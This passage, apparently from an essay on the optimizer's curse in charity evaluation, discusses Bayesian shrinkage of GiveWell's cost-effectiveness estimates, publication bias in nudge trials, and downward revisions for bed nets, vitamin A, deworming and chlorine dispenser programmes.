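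In Karnofsky's model in a follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a single rough estimate can never raise the final figure above 0.5. Four independent estimates that agree can raise it to 1, and nine can raise it to 1.5. But separate cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions. He therefore favoured checking a charity's story from many angles, and choosing charities with strong evidence and a reasonably high estimate over those with weak evidence and a very high one.

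### When shrinkage changes the ranking

When options share a prior and have equally noisy estimates, w is the same for all of them, so shrinkage can't change their order. Several readers commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that if shrinkage only lowers every figure, it is irrelevant to a donor who just wants the best option, and they were right in this case.

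When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice. One commenter imagined ten boxes of gold coins with estimates written on the lids. The first lid read 50 and had no error. The other nine could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them read 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so anyone who picked the highest estimate would have got five fewer coins than the first box held.

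The same thing can happen with charities. In this invented comparison, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale:

| | Well-studied charity | Speculative charity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, as a multiple of the typical option | 10 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| w | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Median after shrinkage | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Mean after shrinkage | 8.0 | 4.2 |

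The speculative charity starts out three times as good and ends up about half as good. Noise probably differs most between fields. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this concern about comparing AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with the short-term benefits of cash transfers.

GiveWell adjusts key inputs sceptically instead of applying the formula to its final results. It says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that this is mostly how it guards against the curse, though it sees some room for improvement. For vitamin A supplements, it reduces the effects found in trials to a level it considers plausible, and it checks charities' cost figures against several sources. Donors who shrink GiveWell's result as if it were a raw estimate would discount some of the same noise twice.

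### The prior is also a guess

The formula needs a prior for how much good charities do. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average of all charitable spending, and noted that none of these figures exists. The adjusted estimate depends heavily on the prior. With an error of 0.5 on the log scale, an estimate of 100 times the typical option falls to a median of 2.5 times if the prior's standard deviation is 0.25, 10 times if it is 0.5, and 40 times if it is 1.

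David Barry, who later rechecked GiveWell's deworming spreadsheets, made a similar calculation in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He took a figure of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis and assumed that the treatment ranked among the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity would save a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if they differed by a factor of 10. He suspected that much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can was about how widely charities differ.

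Some fields can estimate the prior from data. A company that runs many similar experiments can see how much their effects usually vary. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a shrinkage method on online experiments at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods. Charity evaluators have far fewer comparable results, so Karnofsky preferred an openly intuitive prior to a formal one. He admitted that this gives people an excuse to believe what they want. But taking an estimate literally also amounts to choosing a prior, one in which options of any quality are equally common.

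The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Carl Shulman pointed out that if charities' value per dollar followed a normal distribution, no evidence could persuade anyone that one charity was 100 times as good as one already better than 90% of charities. Yet smallpox vaccination and the crop research of the Green Revolution seem to have been about that good. Karnofsky replied that he had used a normal distribution for simplicity, and that the same analysis works with a log-normal one. Ord thought that even a log-normal distribution makes exceptional successes too rare.

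Very high estimates shrink less under a prior with a heavier tail, meaning one with more exceptional options. Suppose that options ten times as good are always one tenth as common. With the same error of 0.5 on the log scale, shrinkage then divides any very high estimate by about 3.8. An estimate of 100 falls to a median of 27, and one of 10,000 falls to about 2,700. Under the earlier normal prior, they fall to 10 and 100. A commenter on the forum version of *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* went further, arguing that the curse is no problem if a few interventions are far better than the rest and the errors are small.

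But errors can have heavy tails too. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, an overestimate as large as the one in DCP2's deworming figure would occur less than once in 20,000 estimates. An extremely high estimate may therefore reflect an exceptional programme or a large error, and how far to shrink it depends on which is more common.

### Which estimates should fall

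Selection and general over-optimism both cause funded programmes to disappoint, but they have different implications for unfunded ones. General over-optimism should make the estimates for rejected options fall as much as those for chosen ones, whereas selection should lower only the estimates that stood out. In the ten-charity example, a perfect recheck would cut the top estimate by a factor of 2.9 and raise the other nine by an average of about an eighth. The lowest estimate would rise by a factor of 2.9. Russell draws the same conclusion from the shrinkage formula, which scales up a surprisingly low estimate.

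Selection also predicts larger falls where estimates are noisier or where evaluators compared more options. Over-optimism alone would not produce either pattern.

An evaluator that rechecks only the programmes it funded can't easily tell whether estimates fell because of selection or because estimates in general are too optimistic. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. He also wrote that GiveWell generally investigated charities with high initial estimates, and those would tend to fall even if estimates as a whole had no bias. Separating the two causes requires a set of results that nobody picked for being impressive.

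### Nudges inside and outside the journals

Such a set exists for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without changing the financial incentives. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial that two American government "nudge units" ran from 2015 to mid-2019. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. One trial tested whether a simpler, more personal email would persuade members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Most of the trials had never appeared in an academic paper.

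DellaVigna and Linos compared these with trials from two published reviews of the academic literature. In both groups, they kept only randomised trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.6 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
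| Share of the control group taking the desired action | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The average effect in the journals was about six times as large as in the nudge units' trials. Some of the gap reflects real differences between the nudges. More than a quarter of those in the journals involved in-person contact, which tended to work well, while the nudge units relied mainly on emails, letters and postcards.

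Selection explains more of the gap. The strongest result fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance in nine of the academic papers and just below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial without a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the average academic effect from 8.7 to 3.9 percentage points and explained about two thirds of the gap, though that share is uncertain, with a standard error of 26 percentage points. When the model also accounted for the type of nudge, selection explained 77% of the gap and the type of nudge about 20%.

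The pattern also matches what selection predicts about noise. In the journals, trials that could detect only large effects reported larger effects. In the nudge units' complete records, they did not. DellaVigna and Linos then simulated what readers would see if the nudge units' trials had been as small as the academic ones, or had gone through the same selective publication:

| Average effect of the units' nudges | Every trial visible | Selective publication |
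|---|---|---|
| Large trials, as the units ran them | 1.40 points | 2.43 points |
| Small trials, as in the journals | 1.39 points | 3.35 points |

Small trials alone caused no bias. Selection inflated the average by about 70% when the trials were large and by about 140% when they were small.

The simulations select trials that pass a significance threshold, whereas a donor selects the highest estimate, so the numbers don't transfer directly to charities. The same mechanism still applies to charities, and it can inflate an estimate twice. An evaluator may take an effect from a published trial that selection for publication has already inflated, then select again by funding the programme with the highest overall estimate.

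The nudge results also support Ord and Shulman's point about heavy tails. A single normal distribution fitted the nudge units' trials poorly. In the best-fitting model, 78% of the trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the rest came from a group with an average of about 5 points. Shrinking every result towards the overall average of 1.4 points would undervalue the minority of nudges that work well.

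Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and nudge practitioners to predict them. The median academic expected the nudge units' trials to show an effect of 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual figure. Practitioners, who were more likely to have run many trials, gave a median prediction of 1.95 points.

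## Closer study of assumptions and the rising cost per life saved

When Jonah Sinick began thinking seriously about philanthropy in 2009, he assumed that learning more about a charity was as likely to make it look better as worse. He later rebuilt DCP2's deworming estimate as a volunteer, then worked for GiveWell as a research analyst. By 2013 he had changed his mind, writing that GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved had kept rising and that, whatever the cause, opportunities tended to look less promising the more he learned about them.

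### From under $200 to $5,500

Sinick's history begins with VillageReach, a charity that works to raise vaccination rates. GiveWell ranked it first in 2009 and 2010. VillageReach thought its pilot project had saved lives for less than $200 each, while GiveWell's estimate, which it considered conservative, was $545. GiveWell reassessed the pilot in 2011 and concluded that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies bed nets, was a better choice. It put AMF's cost per life saved at $1,600. A year later Sinick found a problem in GiveWell's page on nets, and the figure went up to $2,300.

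AMF's figure has kept rising since then. The forum post *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* discusses a GiveWell estimate of $3,340, current in 2015. GiveWell later gave an average of $4,500 for 2020 and a figure of $5,500 for 2021. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) again lists $5,500, as the average for 2022 to 2024.

| Date | Charity | Whose estimate | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
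| 2009 or earlier | VillageReach | VillageReach | under $200 |
| 2009 | VillageReach | GiveWell | $545 |
| 2011 | AMF | GiveWell | $1,600 |
| 2012 | AMF | GiveWell | $2,300 |
| 2015 | AMF | GiveWell | $3,340 |
| 2020 | AMF | GiveWell | $4,500 |
| 2022–2024 | AMF | GiveWell | $5,500 |

In Sinick's part of the table, which runs up to 2012, the cost per life saved rises more than 11-fold, from $200 to $2,300. Only in the step from $1,600 to $2,300 did GiveWell revise its estimate for a single charity, with a revision factor of 0.70. The gap between $200 and $545 is a disagreement between a charity and its evaluator, and the $545 and $1,600 estimates are for different charities, the first for vaccination and the second for bed nets.

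Sinick argued for counting that step too. GiveWell had said that AMF was better than VillageReach even at the time it recommended VillageReach. If so, VillageReach can't have been saving lives for less than $1,600, and $545 was too low by a factor of about three. But GiveWell also said that it saw less room for doubt about AMF's impact, which is a reason to prefer AMF even at a higher expected cost per life. Sinick himself pointed out that vaccines are thought to save lives more cheaply than nets, and that GiveWell had not found good ways for individual donors to fund them. Part of the increase may therefore come from moving to the best option still open to donors.

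The rise in cost looks less dramatic when two net charities are compared. GiveWell's $820 estimate for Population Services International, which Leif Wenar criticised, was the middle figure in a range of $623 to $2,367, according to the passage GiveWell reprinted. Both early figures for AMF fall within that range.

Even for this single charity, the rise from $2,300 to $5,500 isn't purely a revision. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2012 and 2023, and the later figures are averages over grants in different countries. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of young children each year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compared with 0.47% in Chad and 0.25% in Zambia. All else equal, a net would avert 3.5 times as many deaths in the Congo as in Zambia, which helps explain why the 2026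 grant for the Congo costs about $4,100 per death averted, less than AMF's recent average.

### Many small ways to fail

Sinick's main explanation for the falls was that analysts ignore problems that seem too unlikely to matter. Fathers may take nets from pregnant women and sell them. Families may fish with the nets or hang them badly, and mosquitoes may become resistant to the insecticide. Whenever Sinick came across such a possibility, he decided it was very unlikely to be an issue and forgot about it, without noticing how often he did this. He still thought that none of these problems was large and that GiveWell and AMF took precautions against them, but he now believed that together they reduced the benefit substantially.

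Suppose a programme can go wrong in ten independent ways, each of which has a 10% chance of happening and would halve the benefit. Each one lowers the expected benefit by only 5%, so an analyst could reasonably ignore any one of them. Together they lower it by 40% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so an analyst who ignores all ten will overestimate the expected benefit by a factor of 1.7. The chance that at least one of the ten happens is 65%.

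This produces a bias only if analysts overlook more losses than gains. Ten overlooked gains of 5% each would almost cancel the ten losses, leaving 98% of the original estimate. A reader asked Sinick whether he had looked as hard for gains as for losses, since healthier people may earn more and take better care of their relatives. Sinick said he had made no concerted effort to do so and knew of no compelling examples of overlooked gains in lives saved. He expected the losses to be larger because estimates had consistently got worse. This reasoning is circular, because overlooked losses were supposed to explain why the estimates got worse. The record of estimates also contained only one clear revision.

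A better reason to expect more losses is that a model usually describes a programme working as planned. Use of the nets can fall far below the planned level, but it can't rise above 100%. Costs, however, can turn out either higher or lower than expected. New Incentives, for example, needed half the expected money per child.

Once an analyst has accounted for a failure, it no longer inflates the estimate. GiveWell assumes that 8% of the nets for the Congo will be diverted before delivery and that 87% of young children will use nets after a campaign. It also calculates that about half of the nets will be in poor condition after 18 months. GiveWell remains very uncertain even after including these losses. Its best guess is 16x, with the middle half of plausible results between 5.4x and 20.8x.

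Sinick thought that cash transfers had fewer ways to fail than nets. An analyst who expects unpleasant surprises should therefore expect the advantage of nets over cash to shrink, though Sinick still saw strong arguments for nets.

### Would the same happen in other fields?

Besides these overlooked failures, Sinick gave three reasons why estimates fall: unusually high estimates regress towards the prior, people are optimistic, and philanthropic markets are more efficient than GiveWell had believed. In an efficient market, other funders have already paid for the cheapest ways of saving lives, so an apparent bargain usually has a hidden problem.

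William MacAskill doubted that the last reason applies everywhere. He argued that fewer funders are trying to help animals or make the distant future go well, so good opportunities in those areas are more likely to remain unfunded. He agreed that optimism would still be a problem. Sinick had said that estimates fall in every cause, but he gave figures only for global health.

MacAskill also objected to measuring success in lives saved per dollar instead of good done per dollar. His own estimate of the good he could do had gone up, because his first analyses had left out the long-term future. He had come to think that effects on the future were far larger than the benefit to the person saved, whether saving a life cost $2,000 or $20,000. Sinick had acknowledged that nets do good beyond saving lives, but he had not worked out whether the total had risen or fallen.

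The objection is partly right, because a higher cost per life doesn't necessarily mean that a donation does less good. But adding a new benefit changes the scope of an estimate without making the old cost per life more accurate. Effects on the distant future are also much harder to check than deaths from malaria, so this kind of upward revision is weak evidence of how reliable the estimates are.

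### A vitamin A grant that went to plan

In April 2021 GiveWell recommended a $7.5 million grant for Helen Keller International to expand its vitamin A programme into new Nigerian states. In the first two years the money paid for roughly 11 million supplements, about as many as expected, and reached about 2.5 million children rather than the expected 2.75 million. But GiveWell now thinks the $5.5 million spent in those years will avert around 450 deaths, down from the 2,200 it first projected, a revision factor of 0.2. This raises the cost per death averted from about $2,500 to about $12,000. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate fell from 24x for Nigeria as a whole to between 2x and 11x, depending on the state.

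Since delivery went largely to plan, the problem lay in the assumptions about what the supplements would achieve. GiveWell attributes most of the fall to two of them:

| Assumption | 2021 | 2024 | Effect of this change alone on the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with vitamin A deficiency | 25% | 14% | 45% lower |
| Children who would get supplements without the charity | 5% | about 45% | 45% lower |

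Supplements do little for a child who already has enough vitamin A. If 45% of the children would have received supplements anyway, the charity can take credit for only 55 of every 100 it reaches, instead of 95. Two cuts of 45% would leave about 30% of the original value, reducing 24x to about 7x. GiveWell's current national estimate is 9x, so its other changes must have raised the figure slightly on balance.

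GiveWell could have tested the 5% assumption before making the grant. The figure was a rough guess that GiveWell used everywhere Helen Keller worked, and GiveWell thinks it missed the chance to fund a survey beforehand in at least three of the states. The deficiency rate was harder to get right. GiveWell took it from the 2017 edition of the Global Burden of Disease, and didn't review the national survey that replaced that estimate until 2024, after the survey was published.

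The grant also went to states that GiveWell had not assessed individually. GiveWell now rates Taraba at 11x and Adamawa at 8x, but Akwa Ibom and Ebonyi at 3x and Ekiti at 2x. With a funding bar of 8x, it would have paid for only Taraba and Adamawa. Helen Keller had already left Akwa Ibom and Ekiti at the end of 2022 because of GiveWell's lower estimates. According to the charity, the state governments were unhappy, and coverage fell from over 80% to around 60% in official figures.

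The new estimate is also uncertain. In GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, the researcher Stephan Guyenet explains that the Nigerian survey used two tests for vitamin A deficiency. One found it in 54% of young children and the other in 1.2%. GiveWell combined the two results, although none of the experts it consulted could say how much weight each deserved. If it had kept the old deficiency rate of 25%, its current national cost-effectiveness estimate would be 16x instead of 9x.

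The 45% coverage figure may be too high for these states, because GiveWell had to use an average from other parts of Nigeria. Government records for the first half of 2021, before Helen Keller arrived, show coverage of 0% in Adamawa, about 10% in Taraba and 17% to 30% in Akwa Ibom. GiveWell warns that half a year may not be typical. If true coverage were 15%, the grant would have averted about 700 deaths instead of 450. Even 700 is less than a third of the original projection.

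Vitamin A programmes as a whole have not become less attractive to GiveWell. It rated Helen Keller's programme at about 9x in 2017, and a 2025 grant covering eight countries at 25x. Guyenet says the two figures are hard to compare, partly because the older model did not separate locations. GiveWell now chooses countries and states individually, which lets it avoid places like Ekiti. But the data for single states are noisy, which exposes GiveWell to the optimizer's curse. It plans to guard against this by comparing its figures with the views of health ministries and Helen Keller.

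### How long deworming raises incomes

The argument over deworming was about an assumption nobody could yet fully test. In its model, GiveWell assumed that children who took the pills would start to earn more eight years later, and that the gain would stay the same for 40 years. The Kenyan experiment behind the model had followed participants for only about 20 years, and the measured gains seemed to be getting smaller.

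In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, calculated that the economic gains from deworming were shrinking by about 12% a year. Extending that decline over a working life cut the total benefit by 60%. Nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended would then have fallen below its bar at the time, which was 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. The institute thought a decline was plausible, though not certain, because the benefits of cash transfers and psychotherapy had faded in its earlier research and because children who missed the pills might gradually catch up.

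Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that it had given too little weight to a possible decline, but argued that the 60% cut was too large because the institute had started from GiveWell's average across the three follow-up surveys and let the benefit fall from there. If the benefit was falling, that average reflected the middle of the period, and the benefit must have been larger in the early years. Starting from the 10-year result instead would double the initial benefit. The institute later accepted that a different starting value was reasonable and would make the cut much smaller.

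Cohen also thought the apparent decline might be due to chance, since the results were imprecise and their ranges overlapped. The surveys had not measured quite the same thing. A quarter of the participants were still in school at the 10-year survey, and researchers began to count farming profits only at the 15-year survey. GiveWell then looked for other studies that had followed children into adulthood and measured their incomes more than once. Of the ten it found, three showed shrinking effects, two growing effects and five mixed results. GiveWell decided to give equal weight to a constant benefit and a declining one.

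In the end, GiveWell cut its estimate by 10%. Cohen had expected a cut of 10% to 30%, and had calculated that making it in 2019 would have reduced GiveWell's deworming grants since then by $2 million to $8 million, out of $55 million. The gap between 10% and 60% comes partly from the starting value and the equal weighting, and partly from a large discount already in GiveWell's estimate.

### Discounts already inside the estimate

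GiveWell had always discounted the Kenyan results. Pooled over the three surveys, they showed an income gain of about 11%, even though deworming pills seem to do little for most children's health or schooling in the short run. GiveWell's prior, based on the ways deworming might plausibly affect earnings, was a gain of about 1%. It combined the two into an estimate of 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

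GiveWell calls this 13% a replicability adjustment, meaning the share of the effect it would expect to find if researchers could repeat the experiment perfectly under the same conditions. In practice, the adjustment is shrinkage expressed as a multiplier. In the shrinkage formula, moving from 1% to 1.4% after seeing a result of 11% corresponds to a weight of about 0.04 on that result.

The multiplier should change when the evidence changes. In Cohen's example, the prior is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study finds an effect of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Shrinkage gives a final estimate of about 1.1, or 11% of the study's result. Now suppose that the study contained a mistake and the true result was 5:

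| | Study finds 10 | Study finds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate if the multiplier stays at 11% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Final estimate if the shrinkage is recalculated | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Halving the study's result lowers the correct final estimate by only a little over a quarter, because much of the original 1.1 came from the prior, which the mistake did not affect. Someone who keeps the old multiplier still applies the full discount for an implausibly high result, even though the correction has made the result less implausible.

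GiveWell applied the same reasoning to each of the Kenyan surveys. The effects here are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small:

| Time since treatment | Measured effect on income | Share kept | Effect after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23.4 | 7% | 1.6 |
| 15 years | 18.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 6.6 | 19% | 1.3 |

The measured effect falls by more than 70% over the decade, but after shrinkage it falls by only about 20%. When GiveWell extended this smaller decline over a working life, the total benefit was 19% lower than with a constant effect. Giving that result half the weight produced the 10% cut.

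The Happier Lives Institute had objected to this approach before GiveWell published its calculation. It had understood the 87% discount to cover specific weaknesses of the study, such as the lack of replications, and had seen no indication that the discount included a decline over time. It thought that changing an unrelated part of a model to keep the result plausible was arbitrary. It also thought that if GiveWell's prior almost entirely determined the result, GiveWell should say so.

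GiveWell was right about the arithmetic, provided that it had settled on its prior before hearing the criticism. If an evaluator adjusts the discount after every objection until the old answer returns, evidence can no longer change the estimate. GiveWell's estimate did change, but outsiders could not easily tell what the discount covered, and Cohen agreed that the reasoning should have been on the website.

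SoGive, another charity evaluator, checked which problems with the deworming model the 87% discount already covered. The Kenyan results were not statistically significant. If deworming had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 30% of the time for earnings and about 6% of the time for consumption. It was also unclear how the pills could raise incomes so much. SoGive thought the discount dealt adequately with both problems.

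But SoGive found a third problem that it thought GiveWell had largely missed. Dewormed children may have grown up to take better-paid jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. If so, the experiment would count their higher earnings as a benefit, even though much of the gain was other people's loss. SoGive lowered the share of the effect that it kept from 13% to 8.6% for this reason, and to 7.2% after some smaller changes. These changes reduced GiveWell's estimates for the deworming charities from 12x to 19x down to 6x to 10x.

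SoGive admitted that its figure for lost jobs was based partly on intuition, including its researchers' experience of living in that part of Kenya. One reader replied that more productive workers don't necessarily make others poorer and might help them. Another cited an expansion of schooling in India, where wider labour-market effects had offset much of the benefit. The size of the correction is therefore debatable, but SoGive did not apply two discounts for the same problem.

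One untested assumption can also affect several estimates. McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022), in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, noted that higher adult incomes made up 34% of the benefits in GiveWell's model for bed nets, and that GiveWell assumed these gains would last in the same way as those from deworming. A cut of 10% to 30% in the deworming estimate would therefore also lower the estimate for nets by 3% to 10%. Separately, several other corrections to the income effects together cut the estimate for nets by 29%.

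Some of McGuire and colleagues' corrections could make programmes look better. A second long-term study of deworming, from China, would raise the estimate by 22% if GiveWell averaged the two studies, or lower it by 22% after rough adjustments for the different setting. A second study might also justify a smaller replicability discount. If GiveWell reduced the discount from 87% to 80%, a figure that McGuire and colleagues call a total guess, the estimate would rise by 21%. They also argued that cash transfers were 38% less cost-effective than GiveWell thought, because the recipients were richer than its model assumed. Two years later, however, GiveWell did its own review of cash transfers and sharply raised its estimate.

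Donors who want to make their own allowance for optimism also need to know what an estimate already includes. Trials of vitamin A, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, found that it reduced deaths among young children by 19% on average. In the places it now models, GiveWell assumes a reduction of between 1% and 11%, with a median of 4%, because fewer children are deficient or die of measles and diarrhoea. It also takes off 17% because today's programmes give supplements every six months, while the trials gave them every five months on average. A donor who halves GiveWell's estimate because the trials are old is repeating GiveWell's own correction.

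The statisticians Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek found signs that disappointing vitamin A trials had gone unpublished, and correcting for this publication bias halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by using only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths, which would have been difficult to hide. Two veteran researchers told GiveWell they knew of no unpublished trials of that kind. Its estimate therefore does not discount for publication bias, but a donor who doubts the researchers' assurances can reasonably add a discount.

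## Monitoring data from the charity itself and the chlorine dispensers

GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A in Nigeria fell even though Helen Keller International delivered roughly what it had promised. An estimate can also fall because the delivery figures are wrong. Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in Africa and Asia, used GiveWell's money to install all the chlorine dispensers it had planned, and its own surveys showed that more than half of the households with access were treating their water. In 2025, independent surveyors in Uganda and Malawi found about 70% fewer people with chlorine in their water than expected from the charity's figures.

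A dispenser is a tank of liquid chlorine beside a shared rural water point. Villagers turn a valve to release a dose into their container, then fill it with water. The chlorine kills most of the bacteria and viruses that cause diarrhoea, a leading cause of death in young children. Volunteers called promoters keep the tank filled and encourage their neighbours to use the chlorine, which is optional.

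### How the rating rose from about 1x to 7x

GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* (2017) rated the dispensers about as cost-effective as cash transfers, or roughly 1x. GiveWell had little direct evidence on deaths, so it estimated the effect on deaths from the effect on diarrhoea. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) gives a version of the calculation: chlorination reduces the risk of diarrhoea by 23%, and gut infections cause 14.5% of deaths among young children in the least developed countries. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in child deaths of about 3.3%.

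In 2020 the economist Michael Kremer, who had helped to run the first trial of dispensers, shared early results from research that directly estimated the effect of cleaner water on child deaths. Kremer (2022) pooled data from 15 randomised trials. Most were too small to measure an effect on deaths alone, but the pooled estimate was a reduction of about a quarter, roughly eight times what the diarrhoea figures implied.

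GiveWell had doubts about this result. Most of the trials had combined water treatment with other help, such as safe storage containers or handwashing lessons, and Kremer's team could not get data on deaths from most of the trials that qualified. If the missing results were less favourable, correcting for that would shrink the reduction to 17%. GiveWell therefore pooled only five chlorination trials, each lasting at least a year, and estimated a 14% reduction. It left out a Kenyan dispenser study whose result it found implausibly large. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who test anti-poverty programmes, children in villages with dispensers had been 63% less likely to die.

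The 95% confidence interval around the 14% estimate ran from a 32% reduction in deaths to a 10% increase. GiveWell thought an increase very unlikely because chlorination reduces diarrhoea, which kills children, so it used 14% as its best guess. It also had some evidence that clean water prevents deaths from other causes. When American and European cities cleaned up their water in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis often fell too, perhaps because diarrhoea leaves people more vulnerable to other infections. In the historical studies GiveWell found, the median fall in deaths of young children was about 12%.

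For the programmes it was considering, GiveWell lowered the 14% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the place. It also capped the effect at a level it considered plausible, which lowered the estimate for Kenya from 6.1% to 5.6%. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) proposed shrinking the direct estimate towards the one based on diarrhoea instead of capping it. In its model for Kenya, the two estimates were about 8% and 3.5%, and because the direct estimate was less certain, the result would be below their simple average of 5.75%. *Evaluation of water treatment and child mortality* (Sharma, Waddington and Masset, 2024) also raised major concerns about how Kremer's team conducted and interpreted its review.

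The new evidence on deaths raised the dispensers' rating to between 4x and 8x, depending on the country. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, which it rated at about 7x overall. On the page explaining the grant, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, GiveWell staff listed the uncertain effect on deaths among their reservations. They expected the charity's monitoring to provide high-quality data on everything from household size to chlorine use.

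### How Evidence Action counted users

The charity estimated the number of people drinking treated water roughly like this:

users = dispensers × households per water point × people per household × share of households with chlorine in their water

Counting dispensers is easy, but the other inputs come from household surveys. According to Evidence Action's *DSW 2023 Routine Monitoring Report* (2024), staff randomly selected water points each quarter and sent a surveyor to each. The promoter listed the households that used the water point, and the surveyor randomly picked four of them and asked each for a glass of drinking water. The surveyor then added a chemical that turns the water pink if it contains chlorine, and matched the shade by eye to a colour wheel.

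Each of these choices saved money. Evidence Action relied on promoters' lists because a full census would have been slow and expensive. Colour wheels cost about 80% less than digital meters. Outside survey firms charged more than the charity's own staff and did not seem likely to be more accurate.

The sample was large enough for a 5% margin of error in each district at a 90% confidence level. But that margin covers only chance differences in which households the surveyors draw. If surveyors tend to visit the wrong households or misread the test in one direction, a larger sample narrows the margin without correcting the bias.

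The results also looked plausible. J-PAL's *Community chlorine dispensers for better health* cites 61% of households with chlorine in their water two years after a dispenser arrived. Evidence Action's monitoring found 56% in 2023, close to the 55% GiveWell had expected. GiveWell had also made seven predictions about how closely later monitoring data would match its estimates, and six came true. One of the predictions was that use in new areas would be similar to use in old ones. Evidence Action measured both the same way, so a bias affecting both would not have made this prediction fail.

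### Where the bias came in

Promoters maintain the dispensers and encourage people to use them, so they know the keenest users best. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that the samples included too many known users and missed households that had stopped using chlorine or had never started. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, suggested on GiveWell's podcast that surveyors under pressure to meet daily quotas may also have gone next door when nobody was home, instead of drawing another name. Surveyors selected households on paper, so nobody could check the selection afterwards. In the charity's surveys, 66% of people said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey.

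The colour wheel could also be misread. About 40% of the positive readings in the independent survey were at the faintest shade the wheel can show, which is hard to tell from clear water. Crossett once wore a red shirt while watching a test in India, and its reflection made the water look pinker. The charity's own surveyors may have interpreted unclear results in its favour. When Evidence Action began requiring photographs of the tests in 2025, the share of households recorded as having chlorine fell by 20 percentage points.

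Leaving non-users off the promoter's list can't explain the whole error. If 100 households use a water point and the promoter omits 30 that never add chlorine, the estimated share using chlorine is too high, but the household count is too low. Since 2023 both figures have come from the same list, so the two errors cancel when the charity multiplies them. The estimated number of chlorine users is too high only if something raises the share without shortening the list, such as misread tests or visits to the listed households most likely to use chlorine.

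In an invented example, 100 households use a water point and 20 of them chlorinate their water. Four modest biases are enough to triple the number:

| Bias | Share recorded as chlorinating | Households counted as users | Increase in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 of 100 | |
| Surveyors choose keener households from the list | 28% | 28 of 100 | 1.4 times |
| They replace absent households with keen neighbours | 34% | 34 of 100 | 1.2 times |
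| They read a quarter of the clear samples as pink | 50% | 50 of 100 | 1.5 times |
| The list includes 20 households that fetch water elsewhere, which surveyors skip when testing | 50% | 60 of 120 | 1.2 times |

GiveWell's staff have put the number of real biases at "five or six" in one account and "3 to 4" in another. Six equal biases would triple the count if each inflated it by only 20%, and three would do so if each inflated it by 44%.

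The charity did check its surveyors' work. Evidence Action says supervisors telephoned 5% to 10% of the households, and staff looked for odd patterns in locations, times and answers. These checks could confirm that a surveyor had visited a household and completed the form, but not that it was the right household or that the water was really pink.

GiveWell had seen warning signs in 2017, when it noted that Evidence Action tested water only where both the promoter and the household said the household used the dispenser. This would overstate use unless the charity counted the untested households as non-users. GiveWell also wrote that year that it had not thoroughly evaluated the monitoring. It reviewed the protocol before making the 2022 grant, and Evidence Action adopted some of its suggestions. Crossett said the grant was reasonable given what GiveWell knew, but that GiveWell had enough information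 to be more sceptical of the monitoring. GiveWell did lower the estimated number of users by 10% in 2022 in case the charity had overestimated it.

### Three studies, and a lookback that came too early

Researchers came across the problem while studying chlorination's effect on child deaths. GiveWell's *Tufts University — Expansion of Kenya Study of Water Treatment and Child Survival* describes a 2020 grant for the study. Some of the study's villages were also in Evidence Action's programme. When the researchers and the charity compared their data for 2019 to 2021, the number of people drinking chlorinated water implied by the study's figures was only 33% of the number implied by the charity's. But the two teams had surveyed at different times and in different ways, partly during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the comparison could not show whose figures were right.

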